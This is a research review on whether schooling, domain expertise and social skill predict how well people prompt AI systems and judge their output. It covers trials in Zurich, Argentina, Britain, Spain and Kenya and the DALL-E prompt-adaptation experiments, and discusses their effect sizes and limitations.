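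Riedl and Weidmann analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with an AI system. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people working alone averaged about 56%. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 39%. Riedl and Weidmann report that access to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and access to Llama raised them by 23. Weaker performers gained the most, but stronger performers still scored higher when using AI.

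The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. They estimated one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives further details. A model with two abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, and those who improved most on these also tended to improve most on the rest. So the successful users were doing more than copying correct answers.

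Theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Some participants opened by asking for help with "this question" without pasting it in. Others said they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation for a twelve-year-old. Riedl told Northeastern that there is "no special AI skill", only "good old-fashioned soft skills".

How much this shows about people's abilities depends on how the researchers measured theory of mind. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators (2025)*, a blog post from a company that sells a tool for assessing how staff work with AI, says they inferred it from the participants' messages to the AI. That would fit Riedl and Weidmann's finding that a person's perspective-taking varied from one question to the next, and that the quality of the AI's replies varied with it.

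If the blog is right, the result is partly circular. A message that gives the AI information it lacks is a better prompt, and calling the message evidence of theory of mind doesn't show that a prior ability led the writer to produce it. The study would then mainly support the third link, from better prompts to better output. This would also help explain why a score taken from chats with AI fails to predict results without AI.

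Riedl and Rosas add that people who scored zero on theory of mind got no benefit from AI. Their estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. For comparison, they estimate an improvement of 0.80 on questions the AI couldn't answer. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit even for people who scored zero.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) used a separate, more convincing test of social skill in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They had 249 people lead teams of three AI agents through puzzles such as identifying a rare fish. Each agent held clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to get the clues from the agents and combine them within a time limit. In the social skill test, given earlier, participants looked at 35 pictures of faces and named the emotion each expressed.

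People who were better at reading facial expressions were also better at leading AI agents, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.24 among people with equal reasoning scores and 0.16 among people equally good at solving the same kind of puzzle alone. The link is surprising because AI agents have no faces. The test may be measuring a more general attentiveness to others, or attention to small cues of any kind.

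The same people also led teams of humans. Their scores with humans and with AI had a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement error. This is good support for Jones's comparison between prompting an AI system and instructing a teaching assistant. Successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams than less successful leaders, but the two groups didn't differ in education, and the successful leaders didn't write more words.

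In the leadership puzzles, however, the agents had the facts and the human had to ask for them. Usually the person giving instructions has the facts, as the treasurer does, and has to supply them. Asking good questions may not be the same skill as noticing what you have left out.

Social instincts can also mislead people. Thorgeirsson and colleagues describe the participants in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* as bringing misleading assumptions from everyday conversation into their prompts. This is compatible with Riedl's view if it helps to think about what the AI knows but hurts to assume it knows what a person would. Clark made that assumption when he treated his programming agent as a knowledgeable colleague.

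### Artists and equally educated laypeople

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, compared people who differed in domain knowledge but not in level of education. They recruited 50 professional artists, 47 of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, and 49 people who did not work in visual art. They matched the second group to the artists on highest qualification and on whether English was their first language, so any advantage for the artists should come from something other than the amount of schooling.

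All participants used the same image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion. In four trials, they saw a picture and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as possible. In four more, they tried to produce a picture as different as possible from the one shown. The researchers fixed the opening words of these prompts so that participants couldn't just ask for another subject. Participants had two minutes to write each prompt and could use at most 30 words.

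The study measured output quality with software that converts images into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. Identical images get the maximum score of 1. The artists' copies scored about 0.03 higher than the laypeople's, from a baseline of roughly 0.90. In the creative task, where a lower score was better, the artists scored 0.02 lower. Both differences were statistically significant, but being an artist accounted for only about 3% of the variance in scores in the copying task and 1% in the creative one.

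The artists were more likely to name a style in their prompts, and prompts that did so tended to work better. This is an example of the vocabulary argument from the previous section, although an art history student who can ask for a woodcut might do as well as a working artist. Artists also had more experience with AI, but experience made no reliable difference to the results, which is consistent with heavy users having no advantage in Zurich.

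Gilman expects people with broad educations to excel at choosing among AI-generated options. Eisenmann and colleagues had participants choose the best of four images after each prompt, and found no difference in how well artists and non-artists chose. But the four images were usually so similar that none was much better than the others.

The gaps may be small because thirty words leave little room for skill, and because information gets lost when the generator turns a prompt into a picture and again when software reduces the picture to numbers. An artist who captured the mood of a painting but misplaced a tree might get little credit. But some of the artists' advantage might have come from trying harder. The researchers found them through their own professional networks, and 22% of them turned down the payment because they were more interested in the experiment itself.

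Eisenmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the pictures and had it write prompts under the same word limit. It matched the artists at copying and beat both groups on average in the creative task, although the best results still came from humans. Its lead over the artists in the creative task (0.05) was larger than the artists' lead over the laypeople. So a layperson could have gained more by letting a 2024 language model write the prompt than by learning to write one as well as an artist, at least when the model had already been shown the goal.

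### General skill against knowledge of the field

These studies give some support to Goedecke's claim that expertise in the field matters most, but less than one might expect. In Zurich, computer science was the strongest predictor (0.39) and remained a clear predictor when reasoning was held constant, but reasoning was almost as strong (0.35). The artists did better than equally educated people, but only slightly.

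Other research on programming has mixed results. Jeuring, Groot and Keuning found that a test of computational thinking, designed for middle-school pupils, strongly predicted how well adults built software with ChatGPT. The study had only 19 participants, so it is very uncertain how strong the link is. Thorgeirsson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had to explain, to a language model and to another person, how to turn one piece of data into another. People with a programming background did modestly better, but the way participants explained the task, such as giving plenty of examples, mattered more than expertise.

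None of these tasks demanded much expertise. The Zurich panel avoided advanced algorithms and mathematics beyond secondary-school level, and anyone can see whether a meal planner works. A clear-headed generalist may do nearly as well as a specialist on a school budget or a simple website, but domain knowledge probably matters much more in work like Tao's on the Jacobian conjecture.

Most public argument compares studying something broad with studying something technical, but a search found no studies that directly compare the results humanities students and technical students get from AI. The closest was a survey, *Is ChatGPT Massively Used by Students Nowadays?* (2024), which reports that humanities students were more often occasional users of ChatGPT and science students more often frequent ones. Science students were over-represented in the sample, and the Zurich results give reason not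 to treat frequent use as a sign of skill.

The Zurich study included students from different fields, but Thorgeirsson and colleagues report no comparison by field. Only 11 of the 100 students came from the humanities and social sciences combined. Comparing them with the 51 engineering and technology students would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or more. All 11 had also taken a computer science course, so they are an unusual sample of people who chose a broad education instead of a technical one.

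## Trials that compare people with more and less schooling

Everyone in the Zurich study was at university, so it couldn't show whether people with less schooling get worse results from AI. Testing that requires giving the same task to people who left education at different points. Randomly assigning who may use AI also lets researchers measure how much AI helps each group. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, did both with 1,174 adults in Argentina.

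### A business problem in Argentina

The participants were 25 to 45 years old and had all finished secondary school, so the trial leaves out people who quit school earlier. The researchers counted 654 of them as better educated because they had completed more than half of a university degree or other postsecondary programme. The other 520 had completed less than half of one or had never started. The researchers grouped people only by how much schooling they had completed, so the trial can't show whether studying one subject, such as philosophy, helps more than studying another, such as accounting.

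Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria or a food delivery service, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to write a reply that answered three questions about the problem and proposed a solution. The task required no knowledge of the industry. A good reply could earn them up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards. Some participants, chosen at random, also got a chat window with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

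Output quality is a mark out of ten, weighted two thirds on content and one third on writing. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, marked every reply ten times. Two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and their average marks correlated at 0.95 with the model's.

The table gives the results in standard deviations, with the average for less-educated people without AI set at zero.

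| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less schooling | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More schooling | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | −0.408 |

The better-educated group started 0.548 ahead. With AI, it gained 0.834 and the other group gained 1.242, which left a gap of 0.140 (0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242). The researchers report 0.139 because they rounded at the end. AI closed about three quarters of the original gap, and less-educated people with AI did much better than better-educated people without it. The share of people who found the root cause rose from 50% to 84% in the less-educated group and from 65% to 88% in the better-educated group.

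The remaining gap of 0.139 is the figure that bears on prompting, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.31. With AI, the two groups might therefore do equally well, or the better educated might keep more than half of their original lead. The researchers would have needed more than 800 people with AI in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, but they had 244 and 318. The marking scale may also have hidden some of the difference, because 21% of the better educated and 13% of the others scored at least 9.75 out of 10 with AI, which left them almost no room to do better.

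The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but not university attendance. The gains of 1.242 and 0.834 are therefore sound estimates of the effect of AI access on each group, but the gaps between the groups could come from schooling or from selection. Cruces and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for age, gender, employment and work experience. They did not adjust for test scores from before the extra schooling, so schooling may have contributed less than 0.139.

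The same goes for the narrowing. AI helped the less-educated group more, but something other than their lack of schooling might be the reason.

### How the two groups used the assistant

Cruces and colleagues recorded the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant and had a language model classify them. The two groups wrote about the same amount, with an average of nearly three messages and roughly 800 characters in total. Both asked for help with about 61% of the task's parts. They differed in how they asked and in what they did with the answer.

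| What people did | Less schooling | More schooling | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough context and direction in the first message | 28.8% | 35.5% | No |
| Developed the request over two or more messages | 14.1% | 21.6% | Yes |
| Asked for additions or refinements later on | 46.5% | 47.3% | No |
| Gave detailed instructions on how to reason | 0 | 0.174 SD higher | Only at the 10% level |
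| Gave detailed instructions on how to draft the reply | 0 | 0.066 SD higher | No |
| Submitted only text pasted from the AI | 70.2% | 60.1% | Yes |

The measure of drafting instructions covers requests about tone, length, format and audience, as well as limits on content. If writing essays taught people to include these in prompts, the groups should have differed most on this measure, but they barely differed.

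The reasoning measure includes asking the assistant to justify its answer from the data, cross-check sources or compare several solutions, as well as giving it the boss's email. The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant but not the email, so a participant who typed only "What is wrong with this business?" had made an incomplete request. The treasurer had a similar problem with Thursday's vote, but here the missing information was on the screen and participants could paste it in.

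In a March 2026 draft, Cruces and colleagues put the difference in reasoning instructions at 0.183 standard deviations and the difference in drafting instructions at 0.145. In the version posted in August, the figures are 0.174 and 0.066. The conversations and the main results are the same, so the change must come from how the researchers classified the messages or combined the classifications. Because the drafting estimate fell by more than half for this reason, it is not firm evidence that educated people give better drafting instructions.

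Cruces and colleagues think that more structured prompting helps explain why the gap did not close completely. Among people who used the assistant, those who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning instructions scored 0.250 standard deviations higher on the task. Multiplying this by the 0.174 difference between the groups gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap reasoning instructions could explain, about 0.04. The same calculation for the first message, the later refinements and the structure of the conversation gives about 0.06. These measures overlap, so the two results can't be added. If better prompts caused the better scores, prompting might account for somewhere between a third and a half of the remaining gap of 0.139. The researchers warn that these are only associations. Some of the difference in prompting could also come from practice, since 77% of the better educated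 had used AI before, compared with 68% of the others.

The strongest predictor of a good score was how much of the task people asked about. This accounted for 42% of the variation in scores among users, compared with about 10% for reasoning instructions. Getting a good answer in this task seems to have depended mostly on remembering to ask all the boss's questions, and people with less schooling did that just as well as people with more.

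The trial may also understate how differently the two groups would prompt without training. Before the task, everyone with access to the assistant was offered a short tutorial explaining that the assistant needs relevant instructions and context. About three quarters of each group completed it.

### Why the gap can shrink while educated people prompt better

The gap can narrow even if educated people are better at prompting, so the narrowing doesn't show that education matters less for using AI. Suppose that without AI, one person writes a reply worth 4 out of 10 and a better-educated person writes one worth 6. With AI, any prompt that covers the boss's questions produces a reply worth 8, and a really good prompt produces one worth 8.5. If only the better-educated person writes the really good prompt, the gap falls from 2 marks to 0.5, and the remaining gap is due entirely to prompting.

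Without AI, participants had to analyse the report and write the reply, which schooling seems to prepare people for quite well. With AI, many of them only had to ask for a reply. The gap of 0.548 measures how much better the more educated participants did at the whole job, and the gap of 0.139 measures how much better they did when they could hand most of it to the AI. Only the smaller gap bears on the claim that general education helps with prompting, so it would be wrong to cite the 0.548 as support for that claim or the narrowing as evidence against it.

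Other trials, mostly of people in the same occupation, have found that AI helps weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues describe one with 758 management consultants, in which AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. In another, customer-support agents with little experience or skill resolved 30% to 34% more problems per hour, while the most experienced gained little. Neither trial tests general education well, because employers had already selected people for the job. Prompting can hardly explain the result for support agents, because the software suggested replies for them to send.

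A similar pattern appeared in an experiment where students wrote one essay with AI and another without it. All of them benefited, but the less skilful writers gained more. The skilful writers showed no sign of using AI in more sophisticated ways. This challenges the education claim more directly than the narrowing of the gap does, since good writers ought to write good prompts.

A narrower gap in marks doesn't necessarily mean a narrower gap in pay. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such trials mostly examine AI helping workers and provide less evidence about AI replacing them.

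### Where AI did not narrow the gap

*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) describes a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 British adults of working age did three tasks. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Participants had to improve a rude and badly spelled email, assess how persuasive two texts about a universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. Encouragement to use ChatGPT raised marks by 0.61 standard deviations on the email, 0.41 on the assessment and 0.92 on the questions. People with and without a degree gained about the same on each task.

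One likely reason is that the gap was small to begin with. Graduates scored higher on each task, but the difference was statistically significant only for the difficult passage. Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, designed their business problem so that people with less schooling would find it hard. The groups in the British sample may also have been unusually alike, since everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account when most people didn't. Non-graduates who had signed up by the spring of 2023 were probably more curious about technology than other non-graduates.

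The task about basic income is the most relevant of the three to prompting. ChatGPT helped least with this task, and the spread of marks relative to the average was wider among people encouraged to use ChatGPT than among the rest. On the other two tasks it was narrower. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to explain to ChatGPT a task that has no right answer, so their marks depended more on their skill at prompting. They noticed this only after seeing the results. It also does little to show that education helps, because graduates did not gain significantly more than others even on this task.

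Age made more difference than education. People aged 35 or under scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than people over 50 on a five-point scale when using ChatGPT, but little or no higher without it. Adjusting for degrees didn't change this, so the younger people's advantage wasn't due to more of them having been to university.

A debating competition in Spain produced the opposite of the Argentine result. Roldán-Monés ran it with 142 undergraduates in the spring of 2023 and reported the results in *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024). After a first round without AI, half the students received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates. The others could use only conventional internet sources. Judges who knew nothing about the experiment marked recordings of the debates.

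ChatGPT made no clear difference on average, but it raised the scores of students on merit scholarships by 11.8%, compared with 1.5% for everyone else. Only about 21 students held such scholarships, and around nine of them had ChatGPT, so a few unusually good debaters could have produced much of that difference. A second comparison is more reassuring because it uses the whole sample. In it, only students who had scored in the top half in the first round benefited from ChatGPT.

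All of these students were at university, so the trial compares people by ability rather than schooling. It is still relevant because it shows that AI does not always narrow gaps in performance as it did in Argentina. Roldán-Monés's proposed explanation is that weaker performers can catch up when they can paste an answer from the AI, but not when they have to use the material themselves in an unpredictable exchange. The debaters had three minutes to speak and an opponent to refute, so they couldn't paste an answer.

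Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave AI-generated advice to owners of small businesses in Kenya over several months. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, the advice had no significant average effect on revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. The weaker owners might have asked worse questions, received worse advice, or made worse choices among equally good suggestions. Only the first explanation is about prompting, and we can't tell from profits alone which one is right.

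### When people use AI to learn

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested whether academically stronger students learn more from AI. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. On an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group averaged 48%.

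Students with higher grades did not gain significantly more from ChatGPT, and neither did students who already knew more about the subject. The gain was larger for students with more of a skill the researchers call "AI interaction competence", which means writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining the request. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim that broad schooling helps people prompt, since it suggests that the skill is real but that doing well at university does not predict who benefits.

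There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Anand and Idan first say that students rated themselves on this competence before the trial, but later say that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. If students did rate themselves, the result might reflect confidence or experience with AI. Dropout was also uneven, with 20 students leaving the group without ChatGPT and 9 leaving the group with it, so the groups may no longer have been alike. A sample of this size could also easily miss a modest effect of grades.

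The researchers also gave some of the beginners a list of the essential topics and an order in which to study them. These students scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT without the list, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help students with low AI interaction competence the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The evidence that the list helped is weak by the usual statistical standard, but it makes sense that beginners would struggle to ask good questions about a subject when they don't yet know its main topics. The list gave them a little domain knowledge, which someone else could write down for them.

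### Judging what comes back

Several of these results may depend less on people's prompts than on what they did after reading the reply. Judging a reply is a separate skill from asking for it, and someone can write an excellent prompt and then accept an invented statistic. Improving a reply through follow-up prompts takes both skills, because people have to notice what is wrong before they can ask for a change.

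The debating trial gives some evidence that judgement matters. The judges marked how credible each debater's evidence was. ChatGPT raised this mark a good deal for scholarship students. For the other students it fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant, and they did get better at stating their position clearly. Roldán-Monés concludes that abler students were better at getting good material from ChatGPT and at telling it from bad. But the marks would look the same if both groups had received equally good material and only the scholarship students had chosen well from it.

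In Argentina, better-educated people were more likely to paraphrase the AI's text or combine it with their own. Cruces and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the better-educated group's remaining lead, but the scores don't support that. People who pasted the AI's text unchanged scored slightly better on average than those who mixed it with their own writing, and much better than those who paraphrased it. If these differences were causal, the better-educated group's habits would have lowered its average by about 0.04 standard deviations. People may have rewritten the AI's text because it was poor, so the differences don't show that rewriting did harm. Still, the AI wrote better than most participants, so a person's own contribution could easily make the reply worse.

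A person can also get a good result without understanding it. After the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone about the business problem again. The August version adds an analysis of people who had asked the assistant for help with much of the task. Those who worked quickly wrote replies as good as those written by people who took their time (1.97 against 1.88 standard deviations). On the later questions, the quick workers scored 0.07 and the slower ones 0.73. The participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious. But someone who can't explain the problem afterwards probably couldn't have checked the AI's diagnosis of it.

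The trials don't show whether broadly educated people are better at this kind of judgement, as Gilman expects. Researchers could test judgement alone by giving everyone the same set of AI answers, some of them wrong, and asking them to pick or correct one. They could test prompting alone by submitting the AI's first reply to each person's prompt unedited. Neither Cruces and colleagues nor Roldán-Monés ran either test, so their results mix prompting with judgement.

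### Which tasks narrow the gap

| Trial | Groups compared | Could people hand in the AI's text? | Who gained more from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | More and less schooling | Yes | People with less schooling |
| Haslberger and colleagues | With and without a degree | Yes | Neither |
| Roldán-Monés | With and without a merit scholarship | No, they had to debate | Scholarship students |
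| Otis and colleagues | Stronger and weaker businesses | No, they had to act on advice | Owners of stronger businesses |
| Anand and Idan | Higher and lower grades | No, they had to sit an exam | Neither |

Roldán-Monés's explanation fits most of this. AI helped the weaker group more only where people could hand in its text, and the British trial is an exception mainly because the graduates' lead was already small. But the trials also differ in other ways. Only the Argentine and British trials compare people by level of education, and a scholarship or a profitable business may reflect quite different abilities. The debaters used GPT-3.5, while the Argentine participants used a much better model two and a half years later, and a better model may leave less for the user to get right.

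The tasks also differed in whether participants had to work out what to ask. In Argentina, the boss's email listed the questions, and markers gave points for answering them. Shopkeepers in Kenya had to decide for themselves which problem was worth raising. If general education helps people direct AI, it should help more when they have to find the question themselves than when they can copy it.

The school treasurer's task falls between the two. She can hand out the AI's summary almost unchanged, so the Argentine result suggests that a treasurer with little schooling could produce a decent one. But the budget doesn't mention Thursday's vote, and she has no email from a boss to paste in, so she has to realise that the vote matters and describe it to the AI herself. The Argentine trial hardly tested whether more schooling makes people better at that.

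## Experiments on how much the wording matters

The trials measured prompting and judgement together, but researchers can test a prompt alone by rerunning it verbatim. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They collected nearly 37,000 prompts from 3,750 people and reran many of them on a different model, which gives a clean test of the third link, from better prompts to better output.

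### Copying a picture and designing a logo

In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people in the United States each saw one of 15 pictures, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a basket of groceries. They had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the top fifth got another $8. The experiment randomly assigned people to use OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. A third group used DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their prompts.

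As in the study of artists, software scored how similar each picture was to the original. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 (0.19 standard deviations) higher than people with DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up the same share of the prompts in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were description rather than padding.

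Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. Scores rose by 0.0084, so the better model accounts for about 51% of the total gain. Prompts written by people who had used DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher on the same model, which accounts for the other 48%. On DALL-E 2, these longer prompts did no better than the DALL-E 2 group's prompts, so the extra detail only helped if the model could act on it.

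In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, the researchers asked 1,857 people to design a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels. A small OpenAI model compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos and picked the one in each pair that better met the brief. The researchers then used the wins and losses to calculate a strength score for each logo. DALL-E 3's advantage was much larger than in the first experiment. A typical logo from the DALL-E 3 group would beat a typical one from the DALL-E 2 group about 69% of the time, and almost none of that advantage came from the prompts.

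| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from having DALL-E 3 | 0.19 SD | 0.57 SD |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to the prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Rough 95% interval for the prompts' share | 6% to 90% | −1% to 16% |

The last row, calculated from the reported p-values, shows that the well-known estimate of "half" is imprecise. When the task was copying a picture, the prompts' share could be anywhere from trivial to nearly total. The intervals for the two tasks overlap slightly, so the contrast between them is less certain than the estimates of 48% and 7% suggest.

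The 48% is the share of the gain from a model upgrade that came from people adjusting their prompts to the new model. The first experiment measured this by comparing two similar groups who had practised on different models. MIT Sloan's *Study*, a news article about the experiment, has a headline claiming that results depend on prompts as much as on models, but the experiment didn't compare good prompt-writers with bad ones. On DALL-E 3, the adjusted prompts improved results by about 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, but the groups were random and only the prompts differed, so it is better evidence that prompts cause better output than the correlation of 0.48 in Zurich.

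Prompts may have mattered so little in the logo task because the brief already stated the client, the required objects and where the logo would appear. Participants could more or less copy it out, and the prompt behind one of the better-rated logos did. People answering the boss's questions in the Argentine trial were in a similar position. The scoring may also have hidden some differences. Human judges who compared pairs of logos often disagreed so much that their ratings were of little use, and a prompt can't do much to improve a quality that people don't agree on.

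In both experiments, some participants seemed to assume that the generator remembered their earlier prompts, although Jahani and colleagues had told them it didn't. Average scores dipped on the second attempt, and many second prompts to copy a picture referred back to the first. One logo prompt, for example, asked for a change to the book "on the last post", which the generator had no record of. By the third attempt, most people had stopped referring back.

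### A formula for skill and better models

Jahani and colleagues use a formula to work out whether better models should make differences in prompting skill matter less:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Q is the quality of the output, where 1 is a perfect copy. θ (theta) is the model's ability to turn prompts into good output, s is the user's skill, and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. The term exp(−θsx) is how far the output falls short of a perfect copy, and it shrinks as θ, s or x increases.

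A unit of effort is worthwhile only if it improves quality by at least k, so a sensible user stops when another unit would add only k. Another unit adds θs × exp(−θsx). Setting this equal to k gives a shortfall of k/(θs) at the stopping point, so the best quality worth aiming for is 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose k is 0.01 and two people have skills of 0.25 and 0.5. With a model of capacity 0.4, their results are worth 0.90 and 0.95. Doubling the capacity to 0.8 raises these to 0.95 and 0.975, so the gap halves from 0.05 to 0.025. But in this formula, the less skilled person's result stays twice as far from perfect as the other's, however good the model becomes.

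The middle column below shows what would happen if both people got the better model but kept putting in the same effort as before.

| | Old model | New model, old effort | New model, adjusted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Skill 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.975 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.025 |

The better model on its own nearly closes the gap, and people's adjustment to it reopens part of it. Jahani and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for small values of k. But in this example both people adjust by working less. The less skilled one cuts effort from 23 units to 15 and gives up 0.04 of quality. The real participants instead wrote longer prompts for the better model, which improved their results.

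The December 2025 draft of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* states that effort rises with capacity, which is wrong for these numbers. In the journal version, the researchers write only that effort may change with capacity. They call the formula illustrative, and it should be treated only as an illustration.

In the first formula, the narrowing also depends on a ceiling. The gap still shrinks in a second formula that has no ceiling, Q = log(1 + (θ + s)x), but only because skill is added to the model's capacity. If skill multiplied capacity, as it does in the first formula, the gap would stay the same size forever. So the algebra can't show whether Mollick was right in 2023 to call prompting skill temporary.

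The gap between low and high scores narrowed somewhat. When people copied pictures, the upgrade raised scores by about 0.022 at the bottom of the range and about 0.010 at the top. Most of that difference came from the model, and the researchers could not tell whether people's adjustments widened or narrowed the gap.

### Who copied pictures best

David Holtz of Columbia University, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were not software engineers but "people who knew how to express ideas clearly in everyday language". His remark favors the case for general education. The study's appendix, which breaks down the copying results by participants' backgrounds, supports his point about software engineers.

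People who programmed often did worse than others. In the Zurich study, by contrast, computer science was the strongest predictor of good software. This difference suggests that a technical background helps with technical tasks but not with prompting in general.

The second half is harder to find in the data, because nobody tested how clearly participants expressed themselves. Participants who said their jobs involved critical thinking did better on most versions of the score, but so did those who claimed only a little skill at descriptive writing. The latter result counts somewhat against the idea that good writers prompt well, at least if people judge their own writing accurately.

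Jahani and colleagues found no evidence that people with more education did better. People with graduate degrees did worse on two of the six versions of the similarity score, though a more cautious test based on ranks showed no link with education on any of them. The appendix doesn't give the sizes of these differences. Because the researchers examined one trait at a time and older people also did worse, age could explain the result for graduate degrees.

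Another possible explanation is that people with graduate degrees revised their prompts too much. They changed them more between attempts, whereas people who kept building on their earlier prompts tended to score higher. Willingness to start again usually helps essay-writers, but here it may have meant discarding a description that was mostly right. Moderate changes did help after a bad attempt, though.

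### When software rewrites the prompt

Automatic prompt rewriting software changes or expands a person's prompt before the model acts on it. If it worked well, it would make careful phrasing unnecessary. In DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt by default, usually adding detail, before passing it to the image generator. Participants in the third group did not know their prompts were being rewritten.

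When people were copying a picture, rewriting their prompts cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069 (the 95% interval for the cut is 40% to 76%). MIT Sloan misreports this as a 58% fall in performance. For logos, rewriting made no clear difference. The advantage was an estimated 3.2% larger, with an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%.

The true loss from rewriting may be greater than 58%. At the time, OpenAI offered no way to turn the rewriter off, so the researchers added a hidden instruction to use the comparison group's prompts unchanged. GPT-4 still altered 59% of those prompts, though usually less than it did without the instruction.

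The problem was that GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without seeing the target picture. Given "a woman with a basket", it could add a sunlit market or a straw hat, which would make the image more appealing but less like the target. The researchers also showed the target picture to a version of GPT-4 that could read images and asked it for a prompt. The average similarity of the results ranged from 0.734 for its hardest picture to 0.944 for its easiest, compared with 0.669 to 0.892 for human participants. As in the study of artists, the software wrote good prompts when it had access to what the image was meant to look like.

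A rewriter could easily expand the school treasurer's prompt, "Summarise this school budget", into a neat paragraph asking for headings, plain language and a friendly tone. But it could not add that parents are voting on Thursday, because that isn't in the original prompt. The treasurer might assume from its length that the new prompt included everything important.

### Fluency and sentence structure

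Image generators are an odd test of writing because much of the difficulty is in describing what things look like. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on text. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that Chinese speakers had typed into chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each one into English at different levels of fluency. One of the weakest versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", but it still includes the two things the reply must cover and the required length of about 120 words.

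They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models that anyone can download and run. Another model then scored the replies from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request to judge them against what the person had meant. The researchers rated the prompts from 1 to 4 on several aspects of writing. A rating one point higher on any of four aspects was associated with a reply score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

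The two aspects of a prompt that mattered more were its spelling and punctuation, and its content, meaning how fully it develops its ideas with specific, relevant details. The result for spelling and punctuation is a little surprising, since misspelt prompts did not lead to misspelt replies. Content is closer to information than to wording. Vocabulary and grammar mattered less, and in requests for fiction, a richer vocabulary went with slightly worse replies.

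In a smaller test with three models, well-organised prompts also tended to get well-organised replies. People who turn to AI because they find it hard to organise their thoughts in English may therefore get less organised replies.

These figures are associations in machine-made data. The model that marked the replies agreed only moderately with human markers (a correlation of 0.55), and a bad translation can lose some of a request's meaning as well as its polish. The study covers only the first reply, before the user can correct anything. Most importantly for the education claim, the weakest prompts read like those of a struggling learner of English. Native speakers who left school at sixteen write far more fluently, so the difference between their prompts and a graduate's probably matters much less.

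Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, kept the task the same and varied only the wording of the prompt. Five small models had to sort 625 software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe how well it must do it, such as responding within two seconds. Each prompt defined the two classes, and the researchers generated 9,000 paraphrases of 100 pairs of definitions.

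Accuracy varied noticeably between paraphrases, with a standard deviation of about 0.075 on F1, a common measure of sorting accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Grammatical features of the definitions predicted around 40% of that variation. The features most strongly linked to lower accuracy were strings of nouns such as "system quality requirements", long words, and long lists joined by "and". Variety of vocabulary did not predict accuracy.

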